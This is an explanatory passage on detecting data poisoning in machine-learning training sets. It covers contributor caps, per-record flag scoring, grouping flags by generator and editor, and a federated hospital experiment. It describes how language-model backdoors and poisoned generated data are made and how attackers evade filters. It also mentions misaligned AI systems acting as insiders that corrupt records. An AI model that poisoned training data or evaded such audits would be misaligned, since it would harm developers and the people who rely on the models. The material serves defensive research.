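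Waiting periods work better with a limit on new accounts, because otherwise an attacker can open 100 accounts on the same day and wait for all of them at once. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes systems that restrict how many new clients can join in each round. If a developer admits ten newcomers a week, an attacker needs at least ten weeks to get 100 accounts in, but honest newcomers have to queue as well.

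### Genuine accounts that send bad data

An attacker who steals an account gets a real identity and a good history. Suppose the account has already sent 1,000 clean records and the thief adds 50 poisoned ones. The expected number of flags over the account's lifetime is then 65, compared with 52.5 for an honest account of the same size. That difference is less than two standard deviations, so it could easily be chance. But in the latest 50 records, the expected number is 15 instead of 2.5. The developer should therefore count flags over recent records as well as the whole history, and look closely at any account whose device or usage habits suddenly change.

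A thief can also choose which accounts to steal. Konstantinov and colleagues allow for this by considering an attacker who sees everyone's data before deciding which contributors to corrupt. Such an attacker does damage both by adding bad data and by replacing the honest data most useful to the model. A slightly weaker version of their guarantee still holds against this attacker.

Some attackers build up trust themselves. In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a widely used file compression tool. The contributor responsible had done useful work on the project for about two years and become a maintainer. That attack targeted software, but a data contributor could do the same. Counting recent flags would help if the poison arrived suddenly, but only if someone was still checking the trusted contributor's work.

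When an insider corrupts records after they arrive, the flags count against the honest contributors who sent the records. If the provenance log shows who made each edit, the developer can add up flags by editor as well as by contributor. Forethought lists misaligned AI systems alongside employees as possible attackers, so the log should cover automated edits too. Forethought also suggests restricting information about the filtering method, because an insider who knows the scorer and the threshold could work out exactly how much poisoned data can go in under each account without being caught.

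Honest contributors can submit poisoned data without knowing it. Many people now use language models to help write examples, and some may use the same one. Draganov and colleagues made their poisoned data by giving a model hidden instructions to favour a target, then removing any answer that mentioned the target. The data affected models from other families as well as the one that wrote it. Anyone who used such a model in good faith would supply poisoned records under their own name.

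A corrupted generator shared by many contributors breaks the assumption that contributors are independent, but provenance records can help. Suppose that 100 honest people each use the same corrupted generator for five of their 50 records. If the developer groups records by contributor, this looks exactly like the diluted attack, and the audit catches almost nobody. Grouping by generator instead puts the 500 poisoned records in one batch with an expected 150 flags, compared with 25 for clean data, which makes the problem obvious. The developer can then remove that batch and keep everyone's other 45 records. This requires contributors to say which tools they used, and some may not want to admit using any.

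### When suspicious data looks harmless

Record scoring does little to detect poison that reads like ordinary data, but knowing who supplied the data may still help. A set of bland, correct answers from an unknown supplier deserves more caution than the same answers from the developer's own staff. The developer could keep the unknown set out of training, use only a small part of it, or ask how the supplier made it.

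The chance that a flagged record is poisoned can also depend on who contributed it. In the running example, the scorer flags poisoned records six times as often as clean ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a record is poisoned by six. If 0.1% of records from established contributors are poisoned, a flagged record from one of them has about a 0.6% chance of being poisoned. If the rate among new, unvetted accounts is 5%, the chance is about 24%. A developer could reasonably ignore the flag on the established contributor's record and investigate the one on the newcomer's. But the starting rates are usually guesses, and setting them too high for newcomers would penalise honest people for being new.

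When one supplier sends thousands of records, the developer can train a test model on that batch alone and question it. Draganov and colleagues asked models about their preferences and had GPT-5 judge whether something seemed wrong. GPT-5 flagged every evaluation of a model trained on their ordinary poisoned data, but also 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned model. The method detected poisoning much better than their record filters did, though that false alarm rate is high.

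The training sets were entirely poisoned, so a supplier who mixed in clean data might escape detection. Questioning was also much less effective when the behaviour appeared only after a trigger. The approach suits a company that buys from a few suppliers better than it suits the running example, where 50 records would probably be too few to change a test model noticeably.

### Combining the checks

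Each kind of evidence can cover some of the other's failures. A sensible order is:

| Step | Failure it covers | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Admit contributors after an identity check | Cheap fake accounts | Stolen or bought accounts, and dishonest people using their own names |
| Cap how many records the model uses from each | One contributor supplying all the poison an attack needs | Poison spread over many contributors |
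| Score every record | Diluted poison that contributor totals hide | Poison that looks ordinary |
| Add up scores by contributor, then by tool, editor and date | A scorer too weak to judge single records | Poison that the scorer flags no more often than clean data |
| Review suspicious groups by hand | False alarms about honest people with unusual data | Poison that people can't recognise |
| Down-weight or remove | Missed poison from a contributor already found to be malicious | Effects on models already trained |

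The cap shouldn't limit what the developer checks. The developer can ask for 50 records, score them all, and train on 20 chosen at random. The audit then keeps all its evidence, and contributors can't choose which records are used for training. Against the diluted attack, about 200 poisoned records would enter the training pool, and removing flagged ones would reduce that to 140. This is below the 250 that Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed. But the developer would also give up 60% of the clean data before scoring removed any, so this approach makes sense only when data is plentiful.

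When adding up scores, the developer can improve on a simple count by using

ln(*r*/*f*) for each flagged record and ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*)) for each unflagged one.

In the running example, a flag adds 1.79 and a record without a flag subtracts 0.31. The total measures how much better a contributor's flags fit an attacker than an honest contributor. It also makes it easier to compare contributors who sent different numbers of records. However, the developer has to estimate *r*, and an estimate based on old attacks may be wrong for a new attack.

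Attackers may try to imitate honest contributors. The leaderboard study tested a similar check that compared each user's votes with the usual pattern. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever their chosen model wasn't involved, but not those who copied the public ranking. When the researchers published a slightly altered ranking, the copied votes stood out against the true pattern, but the alterations also made the ranking less accurate for everyone else. A data developer may find it easier not to publish what typical contributions look like.

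Reviewers should concentrate on contributors near the threshold, where reading a few records could easily change the decision. In the running example, a contributor with exactly nine flags has about a 27% chance of being malicious, and one with ten has a 75% chance. A contributor with 15 flags is almost certainly malicious if the scorer's errors are independent, so the reviewer mainly needs to check whether an unusual dialect or a faulty camera caused the flags.

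Down-weighting suits cases that the review can't settle. It keeps some of the value of the data if the contributor is honest, but it may not stop a backdoor that needs only a few hundred examples. For a model that could do serious harm, it would be safer to hold the data back until the developer knows more.

### A test with hospitals

In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested an identity check together with a content check. They simulated ten hospitals jointly training a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. Because the training was federated, the content check applied to model updates instead of records.

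An authority such as a licensing board examines each hospital's documents and signs a digital credential. The hospital registers the credential on a shared ledger, and the server accepts updates only from registered hospitals. The authority can also cancel a credential, and in the tests, hospitals couldn't rejoin by submitting a cancelled one.

The attackers trained on real patient records with the outcomes reversed. Some were fake hospitals without credentials, and others were genuine hospitals that had turned dishonest. The scores below give the chance that the model assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

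| Defence | Five fake hospitals | Ten fake hospitals | One dishonest hospital | Two dishonest hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.741 | 0.250 | – | – |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 | – | – |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 | – | – |
| Identity check, then plain average | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.746 | 0.411 |
| Identity check, then median | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.893 |

The median worked until the fake hospitals made up half of the participants. The identity check kept out any number of them, but it couldn't stop a dishonest hospital with a valid credential. Using both protected the model in every case. (For that combination, the fake hospitals sent random updates instead of reversed outcomes. This shouldn't matter, because the server rejects them before looking at what they sent.)

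FoolsGold also did well here because the fake hospitals' updates resembled one another. In another test, five fake hospitals each added different random noise to their updates, and FoolsGold's score fell to 0.464.

Each result for dishonest hospitals comes from only three runs, and the runs varied widely when the server used the plain average. With one attacker, two runs ended at 0.886 and 0.874 and the other at 0.480. The attackers were the hospitals with the most data, which gave them extra weight in the average. Two dishonest hospitals out of ten are well within the median's limit.

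The check's success against fake hospitals follows largely from the assumption that the authority is honest and nobody has stolen its signing key. Tertulino and colleagues say so, and their experiments mainly confirm that the software enforces the rule. The check added about 1% to training time on a local computer. It suits hospitals because public authorities already license them. A website that collects photographs from the public has no such register, so it would have to depend more on caps and record scores.
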